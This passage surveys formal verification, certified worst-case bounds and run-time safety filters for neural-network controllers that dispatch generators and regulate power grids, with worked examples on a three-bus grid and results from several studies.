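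A regulator would still need reason to believe that the proof applies to the grid in operation. Ammann treats this as an open problem for every kind of verified system. For a grid, somebody would have to check the model's line ratings, relay settings and plant controls against those in the field, and repeat the check whenever an owner changed them.

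## Proofs about neural networks that set generator output

Most learned dispatchers consist of a few layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This last step is called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network is a linear function of its inputs, which is easy to bound. But a network with 150 neurons could in principle have more than $10^{45}$ combinations of neurons on and off, and a proof has to cover them all.

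On the three-bus grid, one neuron is enough for a usable dispatcher. Suppose training has produced

$$\pi(d)=d-0.9\,\max(0,\,d-100)$$

as the output of generator 1, with generator 2 supplying the rest, and the input domain is every load from 0 to 200 MW. The cheapest secure rule has a 1 where this network has 0.9. An engineer who tests it at loads up to 150 MW finds that generator 1 exceeds its secure limit of 100 MW by at most 5 MW. The worst-case violation is 10 MW, at a load of 200 MW. If line 1-3 failed at that load, line 1-2 would have to carry 110 MW.

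One more test might find a neural network's error on a grid with a single load, but random testing can miss errors on a grid with many. The 300-bus test grid used in several of the studies below has 199 loads. If each can lie anywhere between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum, the domain has $2^{199}$ corners, and random samples almost never land near one. If the loads are similar in size and vary independently, the total in nearly every sample lies within a few percentage points of 80 per cent of the maximum, so even 100,000 samples may include no case of heavy total demand.

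### An exact encoding of one neuron

A verifier can treat the search for the worst case as an optimisation problem. For the one-neuron network, it maximises $\pi(d)-100$ over all loads in the domain. Let $u=d-100$ be the neuron's input, which lies between $-100$ and $100$, and let $z$ be its output. A binary variable $b$ records whether the neuron is on:

$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge u,\qquad z\le 100\,b,\qquad z\le u+100\,(1-b),\qquad b\in\{0,1\}.$$

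If $b=0$, the first and third conditions force $z=0$, and the second then requires $u\le0$. If $b=1$, the second and fourth force $z=u$, and the first requires $u\ge0$. The inequalities therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly, and the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear programme, for which good commercial solvers exist.

The solver maximises $d-0.9z-100$. With the neuron off, $d$ is at most 100 and the maximum is 0. With the neuron on, the expression equals $0.1d-10$, which reaches 10 at $d=200$. These are the only two cases, so 10 MW is a proven maximum, and the solver returns the load that causes it.

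Under the DC approximation, the flow on each line after any outage is a linear function of the load and the dispatch, so a verifier can include the whole contingency list in the same way. In this network, the worst listed case is the 10 MW overload after the loss of line 1-3.

Each neuron in a larger network adds a binary variable. To avoid trying every combination, the solver lets some of these variables take fractional values, which gives a quick but pessimistic estimate. The constants in the encoding, here 100 and 100, determine how pessimistic it is. They must be at least as large as the neuron's input can get, but if they are much too large, $z$ can differ greatly from its true value and the solver has to examine many more cases. Much of the progress since 2020 has come from better constants.

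### Straight lines in place of corners

Machine-learning researchers have developed a faster method, CROWN, which replaces each ReLU with a straight line above it and another below it, then carries these lines through the layers to the output. For the neuron on the three-bus grid, the output never exceeds $(u+100)/2$ and never falls below $\alpha u$, for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The dispatcher subtracts the neuron's output, so an upper bound on generator 1 uses the lower line:

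$$\pi(d)\le d-0.9\,\alpha\,(d-100).$$

With $\alpha=0$, this bound allows 200 MW, a violation of up to 100 MW, which is valid but too loose to be useful. With $\alpha=1$, it gives 110 MW at a load of 200 MW, which is the exact worst case. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best slopes by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains neural networks. Every slope it tries gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time, and the arithmetic runs quickly on graphics processors (GPUs).

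### Splitting the domain

Optimised slopes always give the exact answer for a dispatcher with one neuron. Two neurons can already defeat them. Suppose engineers retrain the dispatcher and get

$$\pi(d)=d-1.1\,\max(0,\,d-100)+0.2\,\max(0,\,d-150).$$

Generator 1 now reaches 100 MW at a load of 100 MW, dips to 95 MW at 150 MW and returns to 100 MW at 200 MW. The dispatch is secure at every load, but the lowest upper bound that straight lines can give for the generator's output is 105 MW, because the neuron that activates at a load of 150 MW has a positive output weight and the method has to overestimate it. The verifier finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, so it returns "unknown".

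Branch and bound resolves this by splitting the domain at 150 MW, the load where one neuron switches on. For loads up to 150 MW, that neuron contributes nothing, and the bound falls to 100 MW. Above 150 MW, both neurons are on, the dispatcher is $80+0.1d$, and the bound is again 100 MW. Both halves pass, which completes the proof. β-CROWN, the version of this method for large networks, chooses which neurons to split and drops any branch that already passes. Given unlimited time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample, but under a deadline it may end with neither.

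These tools answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the violation ever exceeds 50 MW, so Giraud and colleagues use binary search to bound its size. For the one-neuron dispatcher, the verifier would prove that the violation never exceeds 50 MW, then 25 MW, then 12.5 MW. At 6.25 MW it would find a counterexample, perhaps the 10 MW violation at a load of 200 MW, and the search would continue between 10 and 12.5 MW. If time ran out at that point, the certified figure would be 12.5 MW. A certified violation is therefore an upper bound, and the real worst case may be well below it.

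### Products and magnitudes in the AC equations

In the AC equations, the power that enters the grid at a bus is a sum of products of voltages and currents, and both vary with the load. Linear bounds cannot represent a product exactly. The standard remedy, the McCormick envelope, encloses it between planes. If $x$ lies between $x^L$ and $x^U$, and $y$ between $y^L$ and $y^U$, then

$$xy\ge x^Ly+y^Lx-x^Ly^L,\qquad xy\ge x^Uy+y^Ux-x^Uy^U,$$

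$$xy\le x^Uy+y^Lx-x^Uy^L,\qquad xy\le x^Ly+y^Ux-x^Ly^U.$$

The envelope's error is at most a quarter of the product of the two ranges. If a verifier starts with bounds of 0.95 to 1.05 on a voltage and 0.8 to 1.0 on a current, in scaled units, the envelope is off by at most 0.005. With bounds of 0.5 to 1.5 on the voltage and 0 to 2 on the current, the error can reach 0.5, as much as half the power on a typical line. Loose bounds on voltages and currents therefore make the bounds on power much looser.

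Magnitudes cause a similar problem. A voltage or current with real part $r$ and imaginary part $s$ has size $\sqrt{r^2+s^2}$. For training, Giraud and colleagues replace this square root with formulas that use only maxima, minima and absolute values. The overestimate is

$$\max(|r|,|s|)+(\sqrt2-1)\min(|r|,|s|).$$

With $r=0.8$ and $s=0.6$ the true size is 1, the overestimate is 1.049 and the matching underestimate is 0.990. The worst-case error is about 8 per cent, which is more than the deviation from nominal voltage that a band of plus or minus 5 per cent allows. These formulas are accurate enough to guide training, but a final certificate needs tighter bounds. Those come from applying branch and bound to the nonlinear equations themselves, using an extension called GenBaB that can also split the range of a squared quantity, which has no separate on and off states.

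### Exact proofs on DC grids since 2020

Venzke, Qu and colleagues introduced exact worst-case guarantees for learned dispatchers in *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020). They trained networks of 150 neurons on DC problems for seven test grids of 9 to 300 buses, letting each load vary between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum. For each grid, they solved 100,000 cases and compared the largest violation in that data with the largest one a solver could prove possible.

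The proven worst-case violations were on average 6.7 times larger than the worst violations in the data. On the 118-bus grid, the worst line overload was 15.6 MW in the data and 510.8 MW in the proven worst case. On the 300-bus grid, which has a maximum load of about 23,500 MW, the worst breach of a generator limit was 474.5 MW in the data and 3,658.5 MW in the proven worst case. On the 57-bus grid, the solver proved that no load in the domain could overload a line. The worst cases appeared at the edges of the input domain, as on the three-bus grid. Networks trained on a wider range of loads than the one being verified did better.

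To save computing time in these proofs, Venzke and colleagues fixed neurons as on or off in the encoding if they were always on or always off in the data, which covered more than half of the neurons on average. If an untested load switches one of them, the proof applies to a slightly different network from the trained one. On the three-bus grid, an engineer who tested loads up to 150 MW and used this shortcut would delete one of the dispatcher's two neurons, the one that starts at 150 MW, and the proof would miss its effect at high load.

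Venzke and colleagues also bounded how much more the network's dispatch could cost than the cheapest one. This is harder because the verifier has to model both the network's dispatch and the optimal dispatch for every load. The solver finished within three hours on grids of up to 118 buses and failed on those with 162 and 300. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) addressed the same question on grids of up to 1,354 buses, with a six-hour limit. A proof about cost does not show that a dispatch respects line limits, since violating them can make it cheaper.

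Researchers at the Technical University of Denmark, which Venzke had visited California from, then pursued speed. Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, noted that an earlier attempt to verify AC dispatchers had needed up to five hours even for small grids. They adapted α,β-CROWN, a leading entrant in the field's verification competitions, to power problems. The tool checks one output at a time, but a grid has hundreds of limits, so they used the identity

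$$\min(x,y)=x-\max(0,\,x-y)$$

to add layers of neurons that compute the smallest margin across all of them. The verifier then has to bound only that one number.

One test of the verifier used a 300-bus dispatcher with 1,000 neurons and let each load vary by 25 per cent either way. The verifier found generators above their limits, both at their real ratings and with the ratings raised by 10 per cent. With the ratings raised by 20 per cent, it proved in 18 seconds that no violation exists. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, had not finished after an hour. The test covered generator limits in an intact grid.

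To cover outages, Chevalier and colleagues also made the state of each line a variable, with at most one line out. The verifier then searches over loads and outages together. For the one-neuron three-bus dispatcher, it would return a load of 200 MW and the loss of line 1-3. They tested the method on a grid of four buses and four lines with a four-neuron network, limiting loads to a twentieth of the training range. Gurobi proved the dispatch secure at every line rating they tried. The relaxed problem designed for GPUs gave a proof only at the two highest ratings, and they left the branching steps that would tighten it to later work. There is therefore little evidence that N-1 security can be proved for grids of realistic size, even with DC physics.

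### Where exact verification stops

Nellikkath, Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches in *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow*. Their solver tracks a lower bound, which is the worst violation found so far, and an upper bound, which is the worst that could still exist. The proof is complete when the two are equal. To raise the lower bound, they started from the fifty worst cases in the data and moved the loads step by step in the direction that increased the violation. To reduce the upper bound, they used α,β-CROWN to compute tighter constants for the exact encoding. They limited the solver to five hours per problem.

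The table shows their results for power balance, the mismatch between total generation and total load, as a percentage of the maximum load.

| Buses | Worst case in the data | Worst case after stepwise search | Solver's floor after 5 hours | Solver's ceiling after 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6.24 | 13.64 | 14.39 | 14.39 |
| 793 | 8.68 | 28.89 | 29.71 | 61.76 |
| 1,354 | 24.48 | 24.67 | 24.69 | 24.69 |
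| 2,869 | 11.91 | 23.00 | 23.01 | 77.75 |

The proof finished on the 300-bus and 1,354-bus grids. Neither of the older methods of computing the constants achieved this, and with the simpler one the upper bound at 300 buses stayed at 41 per cent. On the 793-bus and 2,869-bus grids the upper bound remained more than twice the lower bound, so the true worst case is unknown. Results for line overloads followed the same pattern. The solver proved that no overload occurs at 300 buses and that the worst overload at 1,354 buses is 1.54 per cent of line capacity, but at 2,869 buses it only placed the worst case between 42 and 124 per cent. Grid size alone does not determine difficulty, since the solver finished the 1,354-bus problem but not the smaller 793-bus one.

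These dispatchers had an average error under half a per cent and an average imbalance below 0.3 per cent of maximum load. Their proven worst-case imbalance on the 1,354-bus grid, however, is about 30,000 MW, roughly the output of thirty large power stations. The final layer of each network clips every generator's output so that it stays within that generator's limits, but the clipped outputs may not add up to the load.

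Nellikkath and colleagues verified limits only for the intact grid. Their input domain also lets each load vary independently, so some of the worst cases may be combinations of demand that would not occur in practice.

### Certified bounds for AC dispatchers

Giraud and colleagues moved to the AC equations in October 2025. Their test grids have 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses, and each load varies between 60 and 100 per cent of its nominal value. Independently sampled loads tend to average out, so heavy total demand rarely appears in the data. They partly corrected for this by making the loads in the training data rise and fall partly together. They used 55,000 solved cases for each grid and held back 5,000 of them for testing.

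Researchers compared two designs. The *power network* takes the loads and returns each generator's active power and voltage setting. A conventional program then solves the power flow equations for the voltages and line currents everywhere else. This keeps the result physically consistent, but a verifier cannot propagate bounds through an iterative solver, so it can check only the network's own outputs. The *voltage network* predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple algebra then gives the currents and power. A verifier can propagate bounds through that algebra, so it can check every limit.

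The voltage networks were 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than the conventional optimiser, with the largest gain on the 793-bus grid. The power networks, slowed by the extra solving step, were 40 to 140 times faster. Both designs came close to the cheapest dispatch, scoring 95.8 to 99.9 per cent on the paper's measure of cost optimality.

Giraud and colleagues' main innovation is a training penalty on any violation that CROWN cannot rule out across the input domain. Ordinary training penalises violations only in the cases the network sees. They applied the new penalty to voltages and currents after 50 passes through the data and to generator output after 300, because tight bounds on voltages and currents make the McCormick envelopes tighter. After training, they gave the full verifier 100 seconds for each problem on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones.

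The next table gives the certified worst-case violations for the voltage networks, without and with the added penalty. Values are per unit, meaning multiples of a reference value, and the nominal voltage is 1.

| Buses | Generator active power | Generator reactive power | Bus voltage | Line flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 68.89 → 0.73 | 63.06 → 3.90 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 10.96 → 0.00 |
| 118 | 70.98 → 2.32 | 69.34 → 2.53 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 8.25 → 0.61 |
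| 300 | 171.85 → 17.20 | 314.31 → 9.22 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 5.28 → 0.71 |
| 793 | 3,820 → 4.66 | 3,559 → 6.72 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 38.33 → 2.12 |

For the power networks, the penalty cut the certified violation of active power limits by about 45 per cent on the 57- and 300-bus grids, 81 per cent on the 118-bus grid and 89 per cent on the 793-bus grid. The paper's text gives the reduction as at least 55 per cent, but on the 57- and 300-bus grids that is the share that remained. The certified violation of generator voltage limits fell to between 0.00 and 0.10.

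A certified bound limits how large a violation can be, but it proves there is no violation only when it is zero. For the penalised networks, the bound is zero only for line flows in the voltage network at 57 buses and for generator voltages in the power network at 118 buses. In all other cases a violation remains possible, and the bound is often large. On the 793-bus grid, a voltage could lie 0.35 outside its permitted band, which Giraud and colleagues accept may be too much for wide use. The bound of 4.66 for active power equals 466 MW at a single generator, on the usual reference of 100 MW.

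The real worst case is probably smaller than the certified bound. In the 5,000 test cases for the penalised 793-bus voltage network, the largest voltage violation was 0.05, so the true worst case lies between 0.05 and 0.35. The figures without the penalty are artefacts of loose bounds, because no grid could reach 53 times its nominal voltage. Giraud and colleagues also verified the penalised networks on progressively smaller ranges of load. Nearly all the certified violations shrank towards zero for the power networks, but large ones remained for the voltage networks even on tiny ranges. They attribute this to the nonlinear equations relating the predicted voltages to the limits.

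This makes the improvement in the table hard to interpret. On three of the four grids, the voltage network with the added penalty had a larger worst violation of active power limits in the test cases than the network without it, for example 1.48 against 1.21 at 118 buses. Giraud and colleagues argue that their training brings networks closer to the set of feasible dispatches. The test results suggest that part of the gain comes from networks being easier to bound without being much safer. Easier bounding is still useful, because an operator cannot rely on a bound that cannot be computed.

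Another problem with the voltage networks is that their predicted voltages imply a load at each bus that may not match the actual load. Across the whole system, the mismatch in active power averages at most 1.3 per cent. Bus by bus, the penalised 793-bus network met on average only 84.9 per cent of active and 72.0 per cent of reactive demand, worse than the network without the penalty. A real grid would serve its actual loads and settle at other voltages, so the certificate covers a different state from the one the operator would get. Lines with very low reactance make the mismatch worse. In an example from the paper, a voltage error of 0.01 on such a line becomes a current error of about 50.

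Giraud and colleagues point out that operators can clamp generator settings to their limits, so breaching those limits matters less than breaching limits on voltages and line flows, which nobody sets directly. But clamping can cause imbalances, as it did in Nellikkath's clipped networks. Methods for repairing unsafe outputs belong with controllers that enforce limits as they run.

The formulation also models one fixed grid and no contingencies. The loads are the only inputs, and the list of lines in service is built into the equations, so the certificate does not cover the grid after a line is lost. The penalised 57-bus network, though proven to cause no line overloads, could therefore produce a dispatch with the same flaw as the £3,600 dispatch on the three-bus grid, whose flows were all within limits until a line failed.

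### Worst cases when a network switches lines

Some learned controllers change which lines are in service. In dry, windy weather, utilities switch off lines that could start wildfires, while trying to disconnect as few customers as possible. Finding the best set of lines takes more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid, and the operator has less than a day. Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, trained neural networks to choose the lines in a fraction of the time, then looked for the conditions in which the networks' choices would do the most harm.

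They set this up as a contest. An attacker chooses the loads, the fire risk of each line and the weight that the operator gives to fire risk, all within set ranges. The network responds by switching lines off. A defender then adjusts the generators to keep as many customers connected as possible. The attacker wants the largest loss of supply that remains after the defender's best response:

$$\max_{\text{conditions}}\ \min_{\text{redispatch}}\ \text{load shed}.$$

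This problem is too hard to solve exactly because both the network and the AC equations are non-convex. Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues replaced the AC equations with a convex relaxation, a simpler set of conditions that every true solution meets. They then used duality to turn the defender's minimisation into a maximisation, merging the two problems into one. A standard solver found a good answer within about 30 seconds, even for networks with almost 10 million parameters.

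The comparison used 100 random conditions for each network. With lines fully on or off and the true AC equations, the optimised conditions caused 2.6 to 3.6 times as much load shedding as the worst random case on the 24-bus grid. The ratio was 1.2 to 1.4 on the 118-bus grid and 1.1 to 1.6 on the 14-bus grid. Unexpectedly, the attack raised active demand but lowered reactive demand, although heavy reactive demand usually strains a grid. The neural network probably switched off more lines because there was less reactive power to carry.

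Unlike Giraud's certificates, which are upper bounds on the worst case, these results are lower bounds. They prove that the network can cause at least this much damage, so they can justify rejecting it but never approving it. The random comparison may also understate the danger on the 118-bus grid, because the team discarded samples in which the largest networks switched off so many lines that the solver found no valid redispatch. The team regarded these failures as an artefact of the model, but an operator would want to know what happens in those cases.

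### AC limits and N-1 together

None of the studies described here proves that a learned dispatcher respects AC limits after each contingency on a list. The 2023 work covered contingencies with DC physics on a four-bus grid, and the 2025 work covered AC physics on intact grids of up to 793 buses.

Running a verifier more often would not extend the proofs to outages. Under AC physics, the voltages after an outage are the solution of a new set of nonlinear equations, and finding them requires the same iterative solver that prevents full verification of the power network. A voltage network avoids the solver only by predicting the voltages directly, so it would need a separate prediction for every outage. The 793-bus test grid has 913 branches (lines and transformers), so predicting two numbers per bus for each branch outage would require about 1.4 million outputs, before counting generator outages.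 Even one 300-second bound per branch outage would take 76 hours on a single machine, although the work could easily be split among many.

Giraud and colleagues plan to look for certified enclosures of the power flow solution, which are regions that provably contain the state the solver would find. With such an enclosure, a verifier could bound the voltages after an outage without predicting each one. The enclosure would have to be tight, because a McCormick envelope loosens as the ranges of its variables widen. Near voltage collapse, the enclosure would also have to guarantee that a solution exists.

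## Controllers built or filtered to stay within limits

At a load of 200 MW, the one-neuron dispatcher on the three-bus grid sets generator 1 to 110 MW, 10 MW above its secure limit. Engineers who learn this from a verifier can retrain the network and verify it again, or they can correct its output. A short program cuts generator 1 to 100 MW and raises generator 2 from 90 to 100 MW, and the result is secure regardless of how the network computed its output. Researchers build such corrections into the network as a final layer or run them as a separate program called a run-time filter. For control over seconds, they also restrict networks to forms that keep a model of the grid stable whatever the training produces.

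### Penalties, projection and rescaling

Training usually handles limits through a penalty. On the three-bus grid, each megawatt that moves from generator 2 to generator 1 saves £30 an hour. If training charges £20 for each megawatt above the secure limit, breaking the limit still pays. At £40 it no longer does, but the network has to fit thousands of load patterns at once and can still overshoot at some of them. *Pinet* (2025) contrasts these soft constraints with hard ones, which a special layer enforces on every output. Its layer is an orthogonal projection, which replaces the proposal $\hat g$ with the nearest dispatch that obeys the limits:

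$$P(\hat g)=\arg\min_{g}\ \|g-\hat g\|^2\quad\text{subject to balance and security limits.}$$

Suppose the load is 180 MW and a neural network outputs 110 MW for generator 1 and 76 MW for generator 2. Clamping generator 1 to its 100 MW limit leaves the grid 4 MW short. The projection enforces the power balance and the generator limits together, and returns 100 MW and 80 MW.

If the set of secure dispatches is convex, closed and not empty, exactly one nearest point exists. The projection also never moves a proposal away from any secure dispatch $s$:

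$$\|P(\hat g)-s\|\le\|\hat g-s\|.$$

Since $s$ can be the cheapest secure dispatch, the correction never moves a proposal further from that dispatch, but it may not reach it. For example, a proposal of 90 MW from each generator is already secure, so the layer does not change it, and the operator pays £300 an hour more than necessary.

Projection solves a small optimisation problem for every proposal, which can be slow on a large grid. Rescaling takes less computation. The layer starts from a dispatch that is known to be secure and moves towards the proposal until it meets a limit. On the three-bus grid, taking half the load from each generator is secure at any load up to 200 MW, so at 180 MW the layer starts from 90 MW each. If the proposal is 110 and 70 MW, the layer reaches the limit halfway there and stops at 100 and 80 MW. With many generators the two methods give different answers, because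 rescaling moves every generator back towards the starting point even when only one caused the violation. Rescaling also needs a secure starting point for every load.

Both methods suit the DC approximation, where every limit is linear, including the limits after an outage. The difficulty is the number of limits. Giraud (2023), in *Constraint-Driven Deep Learning for N-k Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, a master's thesis, used a restoration layer only for the intact grid and handled outages through a penalty. To compute the penalty he needed the flow on every line after every outage. The DC approximation gives these as the old flow plus a fixed share of the flow on the lost line. On the three-bus grid, all the power on line 1-3 moves to line 1-2 when line 1-3 fails, so line 1-2 carries

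$$f_{12}+f_{13}=\tfrac13(g_1-g_2)+\tfrac13(2g_1+g_2)=g_1.$$

Giraud computed such flows for up to three simultaneous line losses on grids of 39 and 118 buses. His method was up to 173 times faster than conventional ones and close to them in cost. It could not enforce any limit after an outage, and he advised a separate check wherever security against a particular outage matters. On the three-bus grid, his restoration layer would leave generator 1 at 180 MW, because that dispatch breaks no limit until a line fails.

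### Repairs under AC power flow

The AC equations make the set of acceptable states non-convex, so a unique nearest point is no longer guaranteed. *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* (2026) compares methods for handling this. Some solve a linear programme that looks for a nearby feasible point. Others solve the power flow equations for the network's proposal and adjust reactive power when a generator exceeds its limit. A method called DC3 has the network choose only some of the variables, computes the rest from the power flow equations, and then moves the result step by step in the direction that reduces violations. The equations therefore hold to the solver's accuracy, but the inequalities hold only if the result reaches the acceptable region within the allowed number of steps. In a non-convex set, the steps can stall at a point where every small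 move makes the violation worse.

*Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow* also warns that projection can add significant computing time. This matters because speed was the reason to train a network.

*Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) trains a network to adjust generator settings repeatedly, rather than map load to dispatch in one step. The network learns to imitate a convex optimisation problem that linearises the power flow equations around the current state. The paper guarantees a bound on the worst violation of any limit during these adjustments, which it describes as practical feasibility. If the bound is small enough to leave room, an operator could tighten the limits by that amount and keep the grid within the real ones.

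### Filters that accept or reject

A filter that only accepts or rejects commands is simpler than one that corrects them, and it works for any kind of controller. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) presents such a filter for large language models that issue grid commands. The filter applies each command to a copy of the grid model, solves the DC power flow, and releases the command only if the predicted state lies in the acceptable set $\mathcal S$. Otherwise it lists the limits the command would break and passes the decision to a human operator or a certified controller.

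Rafy proves that no released command leads outside $\mathcal S$, under three assumptions: every command passes through the filter, the equipment carries out only released commands, and the model predicts exactly every quantity that $\mathcal S$ refers to. The proof takes only a few lines because the result follows mostly from the third assumption. In 500 simulated attacks on a 14-bus grid, the filter let through no unsafe command. Rafy points out that the program that labelled commands safe or unsafe used the same model as the filter, so this result confirms only that he implemented the rule correctly.

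He then tested the filter with errors in its model. When the load at each bus differed from the measured value by up to 20 per cent either way, the filter accepted 5.63 per cent of the unsafe commands. When the real line ratings were 20 per cent below those in the model, it accepted 30.09 per cent. He assigned the ratings himself because the test grid has no usable ones, so the exact percentages would differ on other grids.

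The same mistake is worse on the three-bus grid. If line 1-2 can carry only 80 MW instead of 100 MW, neither generator may exceed 80 MW, so the two together cannot securely supply 180 MW. A filter still using the 100 MW rating would approve any output from 80 to 100 MW on generator 1, and every dispatch it approved would be insecure.

Rafy's acceptable set describes the grid just after the command, with no further failure, so it does not enforce the N-1 criterion. A filter that enforces N-1 must simulate every listed outage for every proposal, or choose some to skip. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) checks some of the outages and gives a statistical bound on the share of violations among the rest. It can be added to any controller because it leaves the dispatch unchanged. A quickly computed score that predicts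 which outages are dangerous was not enough to choose which to skip, because such scores become unreliable when the grid is under stress.

A statistical audit of the outages a filter skips can fall short of the N-1 criterion, which allows no violations. If an engineer checks 300 of the skipped outages at random and finds no violations, the true share of violations is below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If the filter skipped 10,000 outages, up to about 100 could still break a limit.

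### A conventional controller in reserve

A filter that rejects a proposal needs a fallback, and keeping the old settings is not always safe. If the load on the three-bus grid rises from 190 to 200 MW while the filter blocks all new commands, automatic reserves will supply the extra 10 MW. If those reserves come from generator 1, that generator's output may rise from 100 to 110 MW without any command from the dispatcher.

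In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, Shamseldein (2026) uses the existing automatic frequency controller as the fallback. His learned controller adjusts 48 generators in a simulated 140-bus model of the north-eastern US and Canadian grid. It predicts the next adjustment from the last 3.2 seconds of measurements and actions, much as a language model predicts the next word. Early versions proposed jumps of a gigawatt or more. After he had it output small changes and smoothed them, nearly all its proposals passed the checks.

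The filter runs two checks on each proposal. The first is a linear calculation, taking about 2 milliseconds, that adds the predicted change in flow to the measured flow on each line and compares the result with the line's emergency rating. The second models the whole grid as one rotating machine and predicts the frequency for the next second, in under a millisecond. The filter rejects the proposal if the frequency would fall to 59.4 Hz or change faster than 0.5 Hz per second. The whole cycle, including the neural network, takes about 10 milliseconds on average.

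The filter is fast because it uses a single-machine model instead of simulating all 48 generators, but that model cannot show groups of generators in different regions swinging against each other. Shamseldein acknowledges this gap and analyses those swings separately. The line check is also lenient because it uses emergency ratings, which North American rules allow in an intact grid only if operators can bring the flow back down in time. The filter's ramp limit is 300 MW in a tenth of a second, while a large power station usually needs minutes for a change of that size, so a command that no plant could follow can pass both checks.

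### When no dispatch is secure

At a load of 210 MW, no filter can return a secure dispatch for the three-bus grid. Whatever the generator outputs, losing line 1-3 would put 210 MW on line 2-3, which can carry only 200 MW. A projection layer would fail here because the set of secure dispatches it projects onto is empty.

Disconnecting 10 MW of customers makes 100 MW from each generator secure again, but those customers lose power on a day when probably nothing would have failed. Operators could instead set up an automatic scheme that disconnects 10 MW only if a line trips. Customers would then almost always keep their supply, but security would depend on the scheme working before the remaining lines overheat. A person might also know that neither step is needed, for example because cold wind lets all three lines carry 5 per cent more than their ratings this evening, which is just enough for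 105 MW from each generator. The mathematics does not rank these choices, and the North American rules put manual disconnection last. A filter should at least report that its set is empty early enough for a person to act. Load forecasts usually make that possible for a slow evening rise in demand, though not for the sudden loss of a generator.

### Barriers for frequency and voltage

The limits that apply in the seconds after a disturbance need a filter that looks ahead. Control barrier functions do this by restricting how fast a quantity may approach its limit. Let $h$ be the distance to the limit, so that the state is acceptable when $h\ge0$. The filter requires

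$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h$$

for some positive constant $\alpha$. If the grid starts inside the limit and the condition always holds, $h$ never becomes negative. At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command that meets the condition and is closest to the one the main controller wanted.

In the 50 Hz grid from earlier, the frequency falls at 0.125 Hz per second after the loss of 1 GW. If the frequency must stay above 49.5 Hz and $\alpha=1$ per second, the filter does nothing for the first 3 seconds, while the frequency falls to 49.625 Hz. It then has to slow the fall, which takes 200 MW of replacement power at 49.6 Hz, 600 MW at 49.55 Hz, and the full 1 GW at 49.5 Hz. If only 800 MW is available, the frequency is still falling at 0.025 Hz per second when it crosses the limit, and the guarantee no longer applies.

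*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) extends the method to models that include both the generators' motion and the power flow equations, so it can cover voltage as well as frequency. Real plants respond with a lag because they act through valves and exciters (which regulate a generator's voltage), so the filter has to use up to five successive rates of change instead of one. The researchers tested the method in simulation on a four-generator grid and a ten-generator, 39-bus model of New England. Each control step lasts 20 milliseconds.

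| Test | Without the filter | With the filter | Filter time per step, average and peak (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four generators, 5% load rise, voltage | Within limits | Within limits, larger margin | 1.0, 26.6 |
| Four generators, generator trip, frequency | Outside | Outside by less | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Four generators, 5% load rise, both | Voltage outside | Within limits | 1.6, 26.2 |
| 39 buses, generator trip, frequency | Within limits | Within limits, filter idle | 0.1, 0.6 |
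| 39 buses, 15% load rise, voltage | Outside | Outside, violation 5.6 times smaller | 7.3, 38.4 |
| 39 buses, 20% load rise, voltage | Voltage collapses after 2.6 s | No collapse, still outside | 15.4, 86.9 |

The optimisation took 0.27 milliseconds on average in the hardest case. Computing its coefficients took most of the time, and in four of the six tests the peak time exceeded the 20 milliseconds available. Albustami and colleagues suggest holding the previous command during such peaks, which would leave the grid unfiltered for those moments.

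In three of the tests the generators could not respond strongly enough to meet the limits. The filter still returns a command, because the optimisation may break the condition in exchange for a penalty, but the theorem covers only cases where some available command satisfies the condition. The theorem also assumes that the power flow equations have a locally unique solution, an assumption that fails at the point of voltage collapse. The theory does not cover equipment that hits a hard stop or protection that disconnects it. On the 39-bus grid, the filter supervised voltage at only seven buses, because it needs a local generator to act through and the team excluded buses that began outside the permitted band.

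Albustami and colleagues also computed offline certificates, which enclose every possible path of the filtered grid. They obtained certificates covering 1.5 and 2.5 seconds for two mild cases, each with a 2 per cent load rise and a forecast error of about 1 per cent. The longer one took about 8 minutes to compute. The team also tried to build the filter for a 140-bus grid, but the preparation did not finish in a practical time.

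### Stability from the form of the controller

A learned controller can also be safe by design, so that nobody needs to check each decision. Designers usually use a Lyapunov function $V$, which must decrease along every trajectory until the grid reaches equilibrium.

Consider two areas with a line between them. Let $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ be their frequency deviations, $\delta$ the angle between them, $p_1$ and $p_2$ their surplus power, and $K$ the strength of the line. $M_i$ measures inertia and $D_i$ natural damping. The learned controller in area $i$ cuts generation by $r_i(\omega_i)$. Then

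$$M_1\dot\omega_1=p_1-D_1\omega_1-r_1(\omega_1)-K\sin\delta,$$

$$M_2\dot\omega_2=p_2-D_2\omega_2-r_2(\omega_2)+K\sin\delta,\qquad \dot\delta=\omega_1-\omega_2.$$

If $p_1=-p_2=K\sin\delta^*$, the grid can rest at the angle $\delta^*$. Take $V$ as the energy of motion plus the energy stored in the line:

$$V=\tfrac12M_1\omega_1^2+\tfrac12M_2\omega_2^2+K(\cos\delta^*-\cos\delta)-K\sin\delta^*\,(\delta-\delta^*).$$

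When one differentiates $V$ and substitutes the three equations, all the terms with the angle cancel and leave

$$\dot V=-D_1\omega_1^2-D_2\omega_2^2-\omega_1r_1(\omega_1)-\omega_2r_2(\omega_2).$$

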